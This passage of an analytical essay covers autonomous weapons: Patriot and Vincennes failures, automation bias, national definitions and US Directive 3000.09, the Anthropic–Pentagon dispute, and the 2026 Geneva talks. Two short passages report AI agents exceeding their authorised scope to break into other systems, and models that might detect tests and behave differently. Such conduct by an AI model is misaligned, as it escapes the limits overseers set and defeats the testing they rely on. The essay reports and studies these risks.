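Arkin's ethical governor checks each proposed attack against rules. If Patriot had included it, the governor would have received the Tornado's classification as an "anti-radiation missile" and orders to defend the battery. It would have allowed the attack, because a missile has no crew to protect. The Patriot crew did follow their rules, and the British inquiry found that those rules weren't robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft that the computer had misclassified.

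Arkin's governor also requires a minimum certainty, but a high threshold that is safe when most objects on the radar are hostile can be reckless when nearly all of them are friendly. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights in the 30 days of the war. Patriot wrongly shot down two aircraft, or about one per 20,000 flights, an error rate that would look excellent in a test. Yet those two made up 18 percent of Patriot's 11 engagements, because there were only nine real missiles to shoot at.

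There is at least one case where a constraint might have worked. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that the ship's Aegis system correctly identified a civilian aircraft that was climbing. The crew, who were fighting Iranian boats, reported a military aircraft that was descending. If that is right, a lock that stopped them from firing at anything the system had identified as civilian could have saved the airliner, though they might have overridden it because they believed they were under attack. The same lock would not have helped in the Patriot cases, where the computer was wrong.

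#### Faults

The gun crew at Lohatla were firing at a legitimate practice target when the barrel turned away from it, so a governor would have had no proposed attack to check. If Young is right, an end-stop would have prevented the deaths. An end-stop is arguably a moral constraint in the broad sense, but engineers have fitted such stops for ordinary safety reasons and can design one without writing any ethical rules.

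The computerised boundaries in the gun's electric mode might not have been enough, because software may no longer control where the gun points if the part that turns it breaks. This is another reason to back up any software limit with a physical one.

#### Too much trust

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output even when there is reason to doubt it. The British inquiry found that the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), operators had lost some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft because their training had focused on ballistic missiles for 12 years.

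CSET notes that in some of the incidents Patriot was only in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the computer's mistake, so people were formally in control. Hawley believes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. A general who asked for help after the shootdowns described the operators' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic."

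A moral constraint could make this worse by giving operators another reason not to check a shot themselves. To address the problem, the Army added incidents like those of 2003 to its courses and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. But in 2017 Hawley wrote that the courses were not much longer than before, and that similar mistakes still happened when tests departed from the script.

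The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control, while Hawley doubts people can reliably supervise such a system at all. Both may be right, because people are bad at watching a screen for hours in case something goes wrong, but they may do better if they regularly have real decisions to make.

#### Use outside the intended conditions

Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were few missiles and thousands of friendly aircraft. The Army had originally told crews not to use automatic mode. It later relied on that mode because ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for manual control, and its apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War made commanders overconfident, according to Hawley. He had warned about the risks of such automation in a 1992 paper.

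Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that brittleness and opacity are design problems rather than operator problems, and that the conditions for oversight are largely fixed once a system is in the field. The Patriot case partly supports this, because the system's automatic mode gave operators few chances to intervene. *Machine Failing* (2024) offers an explanation for such designs: developers often hear from military operators only in final testing, when it is too late to change the basics. But the Army chose the training and the mode, so the decisions of operators and commanders still matter after a weapon enters service.

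The standby order is an example of a limit added late. It was sensible, but it depended on an officer remembering how standby interacted with automatic mode. A separate button to authorise each shot would have been safer, because readying the weapon and firing it would then have been different actions.

After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot from firing without specific permission, even in self-defence. This simple limit on use probably protected aircraft better than any rule in the software could have. It also created a risk, because a ballistic missile might have arrived before permission was given. Hawley says that, luckily, no more missiles came.

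#### Speed

A rule that made Patriot wait for a second reading might have saved the Tornado. But if the object had been a real anti-radiation missile, the Patriot crew could have died because of the wait. The case gives some support to Arkin's argument that robots can risk waiting, because an uncrewed battery could have waited without endangering a crew. If it had been destroyed, though, the soldiers it was defending would have lost its protection.

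The burst of gunfire at Lohatla ended before anyone could react, so only a safeguard already in place could have protected people.

### What the record leaves out

None of these weapons failed by trying to get around its limits. But in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents under test had exceeded their authorised scope and broken into other organisations' systems. This is evidence that goal-seeking software can exceed its limits whether or not it is conscious.

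These cases refute the claim that danger begins with self-awareness, since one clear example is enough. They can't show how often such weapons fail or which cause is most common. They are well known because people died or the claims were sensational, and militaries have kept much of the evidence secret. There is also usually no count of the times a weapon worked as intended. Patriot is a partial exception, but its count covers only one month of one war, and nobody has published comparable figures for the Molniya.

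There is also no self-aware weapon to compare with these. A self-aware Patriot might have questioned the Tornado's track, or it might have fired sooner to save itself.

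## How governments define and control autonomous weapons

Governments mostly regulate autonomous weapons by what the weapons do. Officials ask whether a machine picks its own targets, whether anyone can stop it and who approved it, but rarely whether it is self-aware. The main exception is a definition Britain adopted in 2011, which had odd results.

### Britain's self-aware aircraft

*The UK Approach to Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2011), a Ministry of Defence doctrine note, distinguished automated systems from autonomous ones. An automated system follows programmed rules, so anyone who knows the rules can predict what it will do. An autonomous system understands "higher level intent and direction", meaning it grasps what its commander wants and works out how to achieve it. According to the note, such systems "will, in effect, be self-aware" and will need to understand a situation as well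 as a human does. A system that followed rules without this understanding counted as automated, however complicated the rules were.

The words "in effect" suggest that the ministry meant functional self-awareness and was not predicting that aircraft would have experiences. No weapon then in service came close to self-awareness even in that sense. The Phalanx guns on Royal Navy ships were only automated under the British definition. The Molniya is also only automated under that definition, even if it chose its target at Zaporizhzhia as Ukrainian investigators say.

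This made it easy for British governments to promise restraint. In its 2017 doctrine, the ministry kept the requirement that an autonomous system understand higher-level intent. It said Britain had no fully autonomous weapons, did not intend to develop them, and did not expect them to exist for many years, if ever. Britain could say all this and still buy a drone that hunts for tanks by itself. A listener using the American definition would have thought Britain had promised much more.

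In *AI in the UK* (2018), the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence called the UK government's definition "clearly out of step" with those of most other governments. The committee thought the definition limited Britain's part in international debates and made it harder to agree on a common one. It wanted the government to adopt wording closer to that of other countries by the end of the year. The government replied that it had no plans to change the definition.

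Since 2022, the British government has avoided the problem by having no official definition. The ministry's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This involvement can be live supervision or setting the weapon's limits before launch. A second Lords committee asked for a working definition in 2023, and the government again declined. The present policy is still a clear improvement, because it applies to weapons that exist. Its weakness is the word "appropriate", since an officer who sends a drone into a 100-square-kilometre area for three hours has also set its limits before launch and might therefore meet the requirement.

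### China's machine that outgrows its makers

China's definition also sets a very high bar, though most of it concerns behaviour. In a 2018 paper for the treaty talks in Geneva, China listed five features of the weapons it wanted to discuss:

- they carry enough force to kill;
- no human intervenes at any point while they carry out the task;
- nobody can stop them once they have started;
- they kill regardless of conditions, situations and targets;
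- they learn from their surroundings and expand their abilities beyond human expectations.

The fifth feature, which China calls evolution, comes closer than anything else in current official definitions to what worries people who expect self-aware weapons. But a machine could evolve in this sense without representing itself. For example, a recognition program could surprise its engineers by teaching itself to find submarines from ripples on the water and still have no self-model.

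China's definition covers only weapons that have all five features. A landmine has the first four but doesn't learn. The Molniya is lethal and has no antenna for receiving a command to stop, but it reportedly attacks only listed kinds of object, and nobody has reported that it learns. A self-aware weapon with an off switch would also fall outside the definition. In 2022 China proposed prohibiting "unacceptable" weapons with these features and regulating "acceptable" ones, which may be highly autonomous as long as people can suspend them at any time. No army has an obvious reason to want a weapon that it can't stop and that kills indiscriminately, so the prohibition would restrict China very little.

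### The American directive

The United States has the most detailed public rules on autonomous weapons. They date from November 2012, when Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued Directive 3000.09 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The latest public version is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

Under the directive, an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further intervention once someone has activated it. This includes "operator-supervised" weapons, which a person can stop but doesn't have to approve each time they engage. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. It may still find and rank targets, time the shot and steer itself to the target, so a drone on target lock is semi-autonomous.

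The phrase about target groups leaves it unclear how to classify a drone like the Molniya. The drone is semi-autonomous if "the tanks at that petrol station" count as a specific target group, and autonomous if they don't. The classification matters because semi-autonomous weapons avoid the directive's strictest procedure.

#### Appropriate levels of human judgment

The directive's central rule requires designers to make both kinds of weapon so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not require a person to approve each attack. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, the American government explained that the right level depends on the weapon and the circumstances, and that judgment can mean deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon. A captain who switches on a Phalanx against incoming missiles has exercised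 judgment even though she approves none of the shots.

Some flexibility makes sense, because a rule that suits a ship's gun would be far too loose for a drone over a town. But officials can call almost any arrangement appropriate. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the phrase has never had a clear definition.

The people who authorise or operate the weapons must also take appropriate care and obey the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement, according to *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapon System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), the Pentagon's own account of the revision.

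#### Testing

Engineers must test a weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and show that it will finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or ask an operator for further instructions.

The tests are meant to prevent what the 2012 version called an "unintended engagement". The definition, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, covers damage to people or things that the operators didn't intend to target, including collateral damage beyond what the law allows. The listed causes of failure include jamming, decoys and situations nobody anticipated. The 2012 version also required that an unmanned semi-autonomous weapon not choose new targets after losing communications.

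After any software change, engineers must run regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to check whether the change has broken anything. They must also test any new state the system can enter.

#### Senior review and exemptions

Autonomous weapons need approval twice from the top of the Pentagon, unless they are exempt. Before development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve. Before the weapon goes into service, the vice chairman and the under secretary for policy must approve again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition. Four kinds of weapon are exempt from this review:

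- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or overwhelming attack, if they target only objects;
- supervised weapons that defend unmanned vehicles and vessels, with the same restriction;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical means, such as jamming, against objects.

The second exemption lets Phalanx, and presumably Patriot in automatic mode, skip senior review. It is less harmless than it looks, because the targets include aircraft with people in them as well as missiles. Armed forces have decades of experience with such systems, which is a decent reason for the exemption, but that experience includes a Patriot killing an F/A-18 pilot in 2003.

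The deputy secretary can also waive senior review, but not legal review, in cases of urgent military need. A U.S. congressional bill would require the defence secretary to notify the defence committees of each waiver within 30 days and explain the reason.

A Pentagon official told Breaking Defense in 2023 that nothing in the directive prohibits any particular weapon. That year's revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart, ethical principles and a working group to help programmes through the process, but Breaking Defense found no major new limits in it.

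Outsiders can't easily judge how well senior review works because they have hardly seen it happen. In 2022, ten years after the directive came out, the Pentagon official Michael Horowitz confirmed that no part of the department had yet triggered the full process, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*. Perhaps nobody wanted a weapon that needed it, or perhaps programme managers designed their weapons to qualify for an exemption. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that the Pentagon did not really answer months of questions about whether any weapon had since gone through the process.

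### Where the directive stands in late 2026

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that it ordered the defence secretary to update the 2023 directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. By early December, three months after the September 3 deadline, there was no public sign of a new version, so the 2023 text appears to remain in force. The Pentagon may have finished a draft without publishing it.

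Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter that a hurried rewrite could endanger American troops by shortening testing or reducing commanders' ability to exercise judgment. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request would also cut the office that tests weapons in realistic conditions by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

Military doctrine has moved ahead of the directive. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes an unpublished targeting manual approved in April 2026. Its chapter on the future envisions systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and raises the possibility that the speed of war will require completely autonomous ones. Asked about this, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. That may be current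 practice, but no rule in the directive guarantees it.

Hegseth also wants a single Autonomous Warfare Command to run the military's drones. Its target date for first operations is October 1, 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Its commanders will want weapons quickly to meet that deadline, and much will depend on whether testers can still take their time.

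Congress may put some of the rules into law. The Senate committee's bill would keep the phrase about appropriate judgment but explain it with concrete requirements. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and the weapon would have to record the data and logic it used to select targets. The Pentagon would also have to keep a register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. These requirements would be an advance because inspectors can't check whether judgment was appropriate, but they can check for specific features such as a stop button.

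The House version would extend the directive to software that plans missions and selects targets. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, calls this a "big change". CSIS argues that the software behind a strike should itself count as a weapon system. At present, if a program suggests 200 targets in an eight-hour shift and an officer approves them all, with less than two and a half minutes for each, the missiles are semi-autonomous because a person selected every target.

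Neither bill is law yet. Negotiators were still working on a compromise in mid-November, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), and if Congress doesn't finish by January 3, 2027, both bills expire.

### The Pentagon's ethical principles

In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for its use of AI, under which its systems should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Governability is the most relevant to moral constraints. A governable system can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people can disengage or deactivate it if it behaves in ways they didn't intend.

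The principles remain in place, at least formally. In October 2026, ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* still described them as adopted, and the 2023 directive applies them to weapons that use AI. A 2021 memo added six "tenets" for putting them into practice. In KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), Alissa Czyz, who directed a GAO review of the subject, says that the tenets grew out of the earlier principles and are not rules.

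Her team surveyed officials on ten AI projects, including some that identify targets. Most had taken at least first steps to follow the tenets, but four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system once it was in use. Ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample, and some were at an early stage.

The Pentagon's AI oversight office is also tiny. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the office had filled three of its ten posts in February, and that by April the department had yet to complete 29 of 64 planned efforts. The Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy puts speed first. The principles have therefore lost most of their force without being repealed.

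### The dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the AI company Anthropic tried to impose a limit that the directive lacks. It had supplied its Claude models to the Pentagon for work such as intelligence analysis and planning. On January 9, Hegseth ordered suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop two exceptions, for fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans.

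Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that on February 27 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that he would have the company designated a risk to the national security supply chain. Anthropic sued, and a court permanently barred one of the designations on constitutional and procedural grounds. Another survived on appeal, so the Pentagon can still remove the company's products from its systems. By May, the Pentagon had agreements with xAI, Google and six other companies to use AI in its classified systems.

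Anthropic justified the weapons exception by saying that today's best models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and would endanger American troops and civilians. Better models could remove this objection, which is narrower than saying that machines should never decide to kill.

The Pentagon replied that it only wanted permission for lawful purposes and that a supplier's restrictions could put operations at risk. This is partly persuasive, because voters can remove a government but not a company's management, and no commander wants a contractor to switch off software during a battle. But refusing in advance to sell a product for some use is different from disabling it later. NSPM-11 bars suppliers from disabling deployed models without approval, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*. It also tells officials to end contracts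 with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" at odds with the policy, as Small Wars Journal (2026) summarises it.

The word "lawful" is a weak safeguard here, because American law doesn't prohibit autonomous weapons and the directive only sets conditions for them. If the Pentagon tests thoroughly, an unreliable model should fail, and Anthropic's exception would be mostly redundant. The exception matters more the weaker the testing is. A developer's refusal is still a poor substitute for law, since the customer can go to a competitor, and in this case several were willing.

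### The legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops, buys or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Government lawyers check whether any treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes needless suffering, and whether soldiers can aim it at a lawful target and limit its effects. They judge the weapon by its normal, expected use, because almost any weapon can be misused.

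More than 170 states have joined the protocol, including Britain, China, Russia and Ukraine, but perhaps only twenty are known to review weapons systematically. Those twenty include Britain, Australia, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden. The United States never ratified the protocol but has reviewed its weapons under its own policy since 1974. Each state judges its own weapons and none has to publish the results, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether a review was careful.

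An ordinary shell raises few problems for legal review because its effects will be about the same next year. With an autonomous weapon, lawyers also have to assess how it chooses targets, and an update can change that overnight. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) starts from the familiar point that battlefield technology changes faster than militaries do. States disagree about when a changed weapon becomes a new one. Adding "person with rifle" to the target list surely makes it new, unlike correcting a spelling mistake in a menu. A retrained recognition model is harder to classify because it may have the same target list and a better average score but make a new mistake that nobody has looked for.

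One answer is to review faster. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* reprints a Pentagon announcement about weapons that shoot down drones. Under the announced policy, lawyers should generally finish reviewing these weapons within ten days, and safety officials need not repeat their own reviews unless a material change creates a new risk. But a unit that updates its software every two weeks would then spend ten days out of every fourteen under legal review, and someone would soon start classifying most updates as immaterial.

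A better approach is to approve the weapon within stated limits, such as certain targets, certain terrain and a maximum error rate on a fixed set of test images. Engineers could then update the software freely while the weapon stayed within those limits, and lawyers would review any update that took it outside them. This can't work for a weapon that keeps learning after launch, because nobody has reviewed the version that fires.

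### One drone, from proposal to strike

Suppose the US Army wants a drone that flies to an area of countryside five kilometres square, searches for mobile missile launchers for up to 40 minutes, and dives on the first one it recognises without human approval. The drone is autonomous, lethal and offensive, so no exemption applies.

In the review stage, the two under secretaries and the vice chairman are responsible for the decision to develop the drone, and an Army lawyer is responsible for the legal opinion. She approves the drone for use in areas with few civilians, and only against launchers.

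**Testing.** The programme manager is responsible for the design, and the Army's testers are responsible for the trials. In 400 test flights, the drone dives on a fuel lorry six times, always when the lorry's hose is raised. Engineers retrain the software and repeat the trials, and the drone no longer makes the mistake. The senior officials, now including the one responsible for acquisition, approve the drone for service.

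**Authorisation.** A senior commander issues the rules of engagement. A brigade commander then chooses the area and the time. As the last person to assess the attack as a whole, he is responsible for judging whether civilians are likely to be there, whether the launchers are worth the risk, and whether he could use something safer.

A sergeant who loads the coordinates and launches the weapon is responsible for following the procedure, so she is at fault if she types the wrong grid square.

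The drone finds a combine harvester with its unloading pipe folded back along the roof, classifies it as a launcher and kills the farmer. Nobody had tested the drone on harvesters. The brigade commander knew it was September but had no report of farm work.

The law of command responsibility makes a commander criminally liable if he knew, or should have known, that his subordinates were committing crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. It doesn't fit this case well, because a drone isn't legally a subordinate and can't commit a crime. Prosecutors would have to look at the commander's own decision to launch, and an honest and reasonable mistake is not a war crime. He would be at much greater legal risk if he had read a report about harvesters and ignored it.

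NSPM-11 states that commanders at every level remain personally accountable for their obligations. In practice that could mean a reprimand or a lost command, as an Army board recommended for the officer in the F/A-18 case. The state can also owe compensation when its forces break the law, even if no individual is guilty. Under policy, then, someone is always accountable, but that doesn't settle the philosophical question of whether that person deserves the blame. Many people were responsible for parts of this attack, and each can reasonably point to a part someone else played.

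### Limits inside the machine, and signs of self-awareness

None of these rules requires anything like Arkin's ethical governor, or requires a weapon to recognise a civilian or a white flag by itself, but some require simpler limits. The directive requires a weapon to break off or request instructions if it can't finish an engagement within its set time and area. This is a moral constraint in the broad sense that it limits what the weapon does. A legal review can also lead to a built-in constraint. If soldiers are likely to surrender where a weapon will operate, a lawyer might refuse to approve it unless it can recognise surrender, but she could instead restrict it to places where surrender is unlikely.

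| Rule | Limits required inside the machine | If the weapon seemed self-aware |
|---|---|---|
| British doctrine, 2011 | None stated | It might at last count as autonomous |
| British policy since 2022 | Whatever human involvement needs | No special rule; people must still be suitably involved |
| China's proposal | A way to suspend it | Prohibited only if it had all five features |
| Directive 3000.09 | Break off or ask when outside its limits | More tests if its behaviour had changed |
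| 2020 principles | Detect and avoid unintended effects; allow deactivation | Grounds to switch it off if it behaved in unintended ways |
| Article 36 review | None directly; a reviewer may insist on some | A new review if the change affected lawful use |

Leaving self-awareness out of these rules is mostly a strength. An officer who sees a drone circling away from its recall point can ground it under the 2020 principles without first deciding whether it has a self. If Britain had based its controls on the 2011 definition, she might have had to settle that question first. However, the rules protect only people, so even if the drone could suffer, they would give no one a reason to hesitate before switching it off.

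Testing would be the weak point, because the directive relies on a weapon behaving in trials roughly as it will in battle. Anthropic's blackmail experiments with Claude Sonnet 4.5 give a reason to doubt this for weapons directed by language models, which might recognise a trial and behave differently. Testers could check for this by examining the software's internal states or by making trials hard to distinguish from real missions, but the directive's public text includes no instruction to do either.

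## International negotiations on autonomous weapons

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. National rules such as the American directive bind only the states that wrote them, so diplomats have been discussing common rules in Geneva since 2014. In September 2026 they agreed on an outline of what such rules might contain, and in November they gave themselves two more years to turn it into an "instrument". They haven't decided whether the instrument will be legally binding.

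### The Convention and its expert group

Talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties, including the United States, Russia and China. Its restrictions are in protocols on particular weapons, such as mines and incendiary weapons, and the parties can add a protocol when they agree that a new weapon needs one. In 1995 they added one on lasers designed to blind people, before any army had used them widely.

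The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. Human Rights Watch (2026), in a joint statement with Amnesty International and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, accused some states of "weaponizing" this rule to prevent progress. One advantage of the rule is that no protocol can pass over the objections of the countries most likely to use the weapon, although a protocol would bind only the countries that accepted it.

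In 2023 the parties asked a group of governmental experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" without prejudging its nature. The group could discuss the content of the rules without deciding whether they would become a treaty. This kept opponents of a treaty in the talks but postponed the main disagreement. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said it met formally for 30 days over three years, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

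### What the group agreed in September 2026

The group officially adopted its non-binding report on Friday, 4 September, although the talks continued overnight. That afternoon the chair had proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic fiction that lets a meeting run past its deadline. Delegations kept changing the report until the last hours, so a measure in the July draft may not have survived in the same words. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute. Nicole van Rooijen, director of Stop Killer Robots, told Reuters that they had "substantially diluted" three years of work, according to The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*.

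#### The definition

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's working draft from that December, defines a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. By September the wording was "is capable of". According to a United Nations transcript, the chair explained hours before the adoption that the group understood the definition to depend on what a system can do, not on its main function or intended purpose. On this reading, a Patriot battery probably counts as an autonomous weapon even in semi-automatic mode, because it can also fire by itself.

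The chair also explained the phrase "specific group of targets", which resembles a phrase that the American directive leaves unclear. He said it means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves identified, such as a particular formation. If they choose only a category of target, and the machine decides which objects in that category to attack, the weapon is autonomous. The Molniya at Zaporizhzhia would count as autonomous if its software did pick an object from a list after a person had picked the petrol station. No delegation objected when he asked for comments, but his explanation isn't part of the definition, and a government could dispute it later.

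#### Human control and limits on use

The July draft required human judgement and control, and listed measures for achieving them. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) describes four:

- a responsible chain of command, so that a person can assess whether the use of the weapon meets legal obligations and ethical considerations;
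- limits on scale, type of target, time, area and number of engagements;
- assurance that only a person can change the weapon's targets and mission parameters;
- the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon.

The second measure lists the kinds of limit but apparently gives no figures. A commander who restricts a drone to 40 minutes over a few fields and one who allows it three days over a province could both claim to have set limits on time and area.

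Human Rights Watch also wanted "human" to modify both "judgment" and "control". The chair's summary after the adoption used the phrase "control and human judgment", in which "human" modifies only "judgment". A government could use this wording to argue that software may supply some of the control. Türkiye recorded a similar interpretation before the adoption. It doesn't think the elements require constant direct human control at every phase, or prevent a weapon from navigating or protecting itself within limits that a person authorised beforehand.

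#### Testing

Under the July draft, states would have to test autonomous weapons in realistic and varied conditions. They would also have to ensure that the weapons identify, select and engage targets predictably and reliably enough, and that people can trace and explain how they work. On 3 September the chair made what he called a small amendment. He explains in the transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) that ensuring that people understand a weapon is difficult, so the revised draft required only that the weapon "can be understood". His summary of the adopted report uses the same words. This is a loss, because a state could meet the weaker requirement by writing an accurate manual that no operator reads.

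He also deleted a paragraph that, according to Austria, covered manufacturing and other issues. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened states' existing duties.

#### Consciousness and machine morality

The chair's summary doesn't mention consciousness, self-awareness or moral machines, and neither do the detailed accounts by Human Rights Watch and the Red Cross. Ethics does come up, but as something a person in the chain of command has to consider. In *Box V* (2026), Stop Killer Robots welcomed a sentence in the March draft under which responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines. An older summary by the negotiating group's chair, reproduced in Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS' work*, states that the laws of war impose obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not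 machines".

A self-aware weapon would therefore come under the same rules as any other autonomous weapon. The most relevant measure allows only a person to change a weapon's targets. If a machine rewrote its own goals, its owner would have failed to meet that requirement, even if no one could tell whether the machine was conscious.

### Two more years

The parties to the Convention hold a review conference every five years. The seventh began on 16 November 2026 and ended in the early hours of 21 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, as Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries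 agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

The expert group now has 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument on how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons. In 2028 it is supposed to recommend a legal form for the instrument, which could be a binding protocol. The parties would have to adopt the protocol by consensus, and it would take effect only six months after twenty states had accepted it. Even if everything goes smoothly, binding rules are unlikely before 2029.

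The Greek outlet InfoCom, citing diplomats, reports that some formal sessions were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure. The procedural disputes also kept the parties from reviewing how well states carry out the existing protocols.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement", as did the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026. Nakamitsu told reporters the path to one was "still open", Anews reports. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down" and complained that states had shut observers out of many discussions. A diplomat from a country that wants new law called the result disappointing but said it could have been much worse, InfoCom reports.

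The group is no longer limited to producing "elements", and it has a deadline for recommending a legal form. But no state that opposed a treaty in November has promised to accept one in 2028.

### The vote in New York

In October 2026 the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. Hürriyet Daily News (2026) reports that 163 states voted in favour and five against: the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea.

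Every UN member has a seat on the First Committee, but the full Assembly still has to vote on the committee's resolutions, usually in December. Even the Assembly's resolutions on such matters don't bind states, so the October vote is better evidence of governments' opinions than of what they would sign. Fewer governments pressed for a treaty in Geneva, where Stop Killer Robots counted just over 95.

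### What the two sides want

Russia told the preparatory meeting in September that the laws of war already apply fully to weapons with artificial intelligence. It saw no convincing argument for further restrictions or bans, and it expects these weapons to reduce the harm of war. It accepts that people must control them but wants each state to decide how.

Russia is right that existing law covers autonomous weapons. An army that deliberately sends one against civilians commits a crime. But the rules were written for people making decisions about attacks, and states disagree about how far a commander can make that decision hours before a machine finds its target. They will go on disagreeing if each state chooses its own form of control. Nobody has published the error rates that would support Russia's prediction about harm, or Ronald Arkin's similar hope that robots will behave better than soldiers.

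The Straits Times reports that the United States also prefers national guidelines to binding international rules, and that in September it sought flexibility in the wording about human judgment. This is consistent with its own directive. The July draft already allowed some flexibility, because it listed types of limits and let commanders choose the amounts.

Some governments' positions on a treaty are less clear. Türkiye joined the consensus in September but insisted that the elements should not become the basis for a binding instrument. China and Britain welcomed the report and wanted further work under the Convention, but did not ask for a treaty in their statements at the preparatory meeting.

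Supporters of a treaty think more discussion will achieve little. Austria warned in September that another mandate only to deliberate would not settle any outstanding issues. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states that were ready by August to negotiate on the basis of the group's text. The campaigners want rules before armies depend on the weapons, much as Wallach did when he proposed a prohibition in 2013.

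If consensus keeps failing, supporters of a treaty could negotiate through the General Assembly instead of the Convention, because a majority can decide there. Governments that wanted to ban anti-personnel mines left the Convention's process and concluded their own treaty in 1997, which the United States, Russia and China never joined. A treaty on autonomous weapons made the same way could be much stricter than anything Russia would accept, but it wouldn't bind Russia. Russia says that discussing the subject elsewhere would be counterproductive, but it also has an interest in keeping the talks in Geneva, where it can block decisions.

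### Banning some weapons and regulating the rest

Under most treaty proposals, states would prohibit some autonomous weapons outright and regulate the others. At the September meeting, Switzerland called this the "two-tier approach" and made keeping it one of its criteria for an acceptable text.

The main prohibition in the July draft covers weapons with effects that people can't anticipate and limit in an attack as the laws of war require. Such attacks are already illegal, so the prohibition mostly applies an existing rule to autonomous weapons.

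The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, accepted the July draft as a basis for negotiation but wants it to go further. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes two additions. One would ban autonomous weapons that target people, including any that a person sets off by being near them. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not create a serious risk of unlawful attacks on civilians, or on soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also fears that police forces, armed groups and criminals would acquire the weapons.

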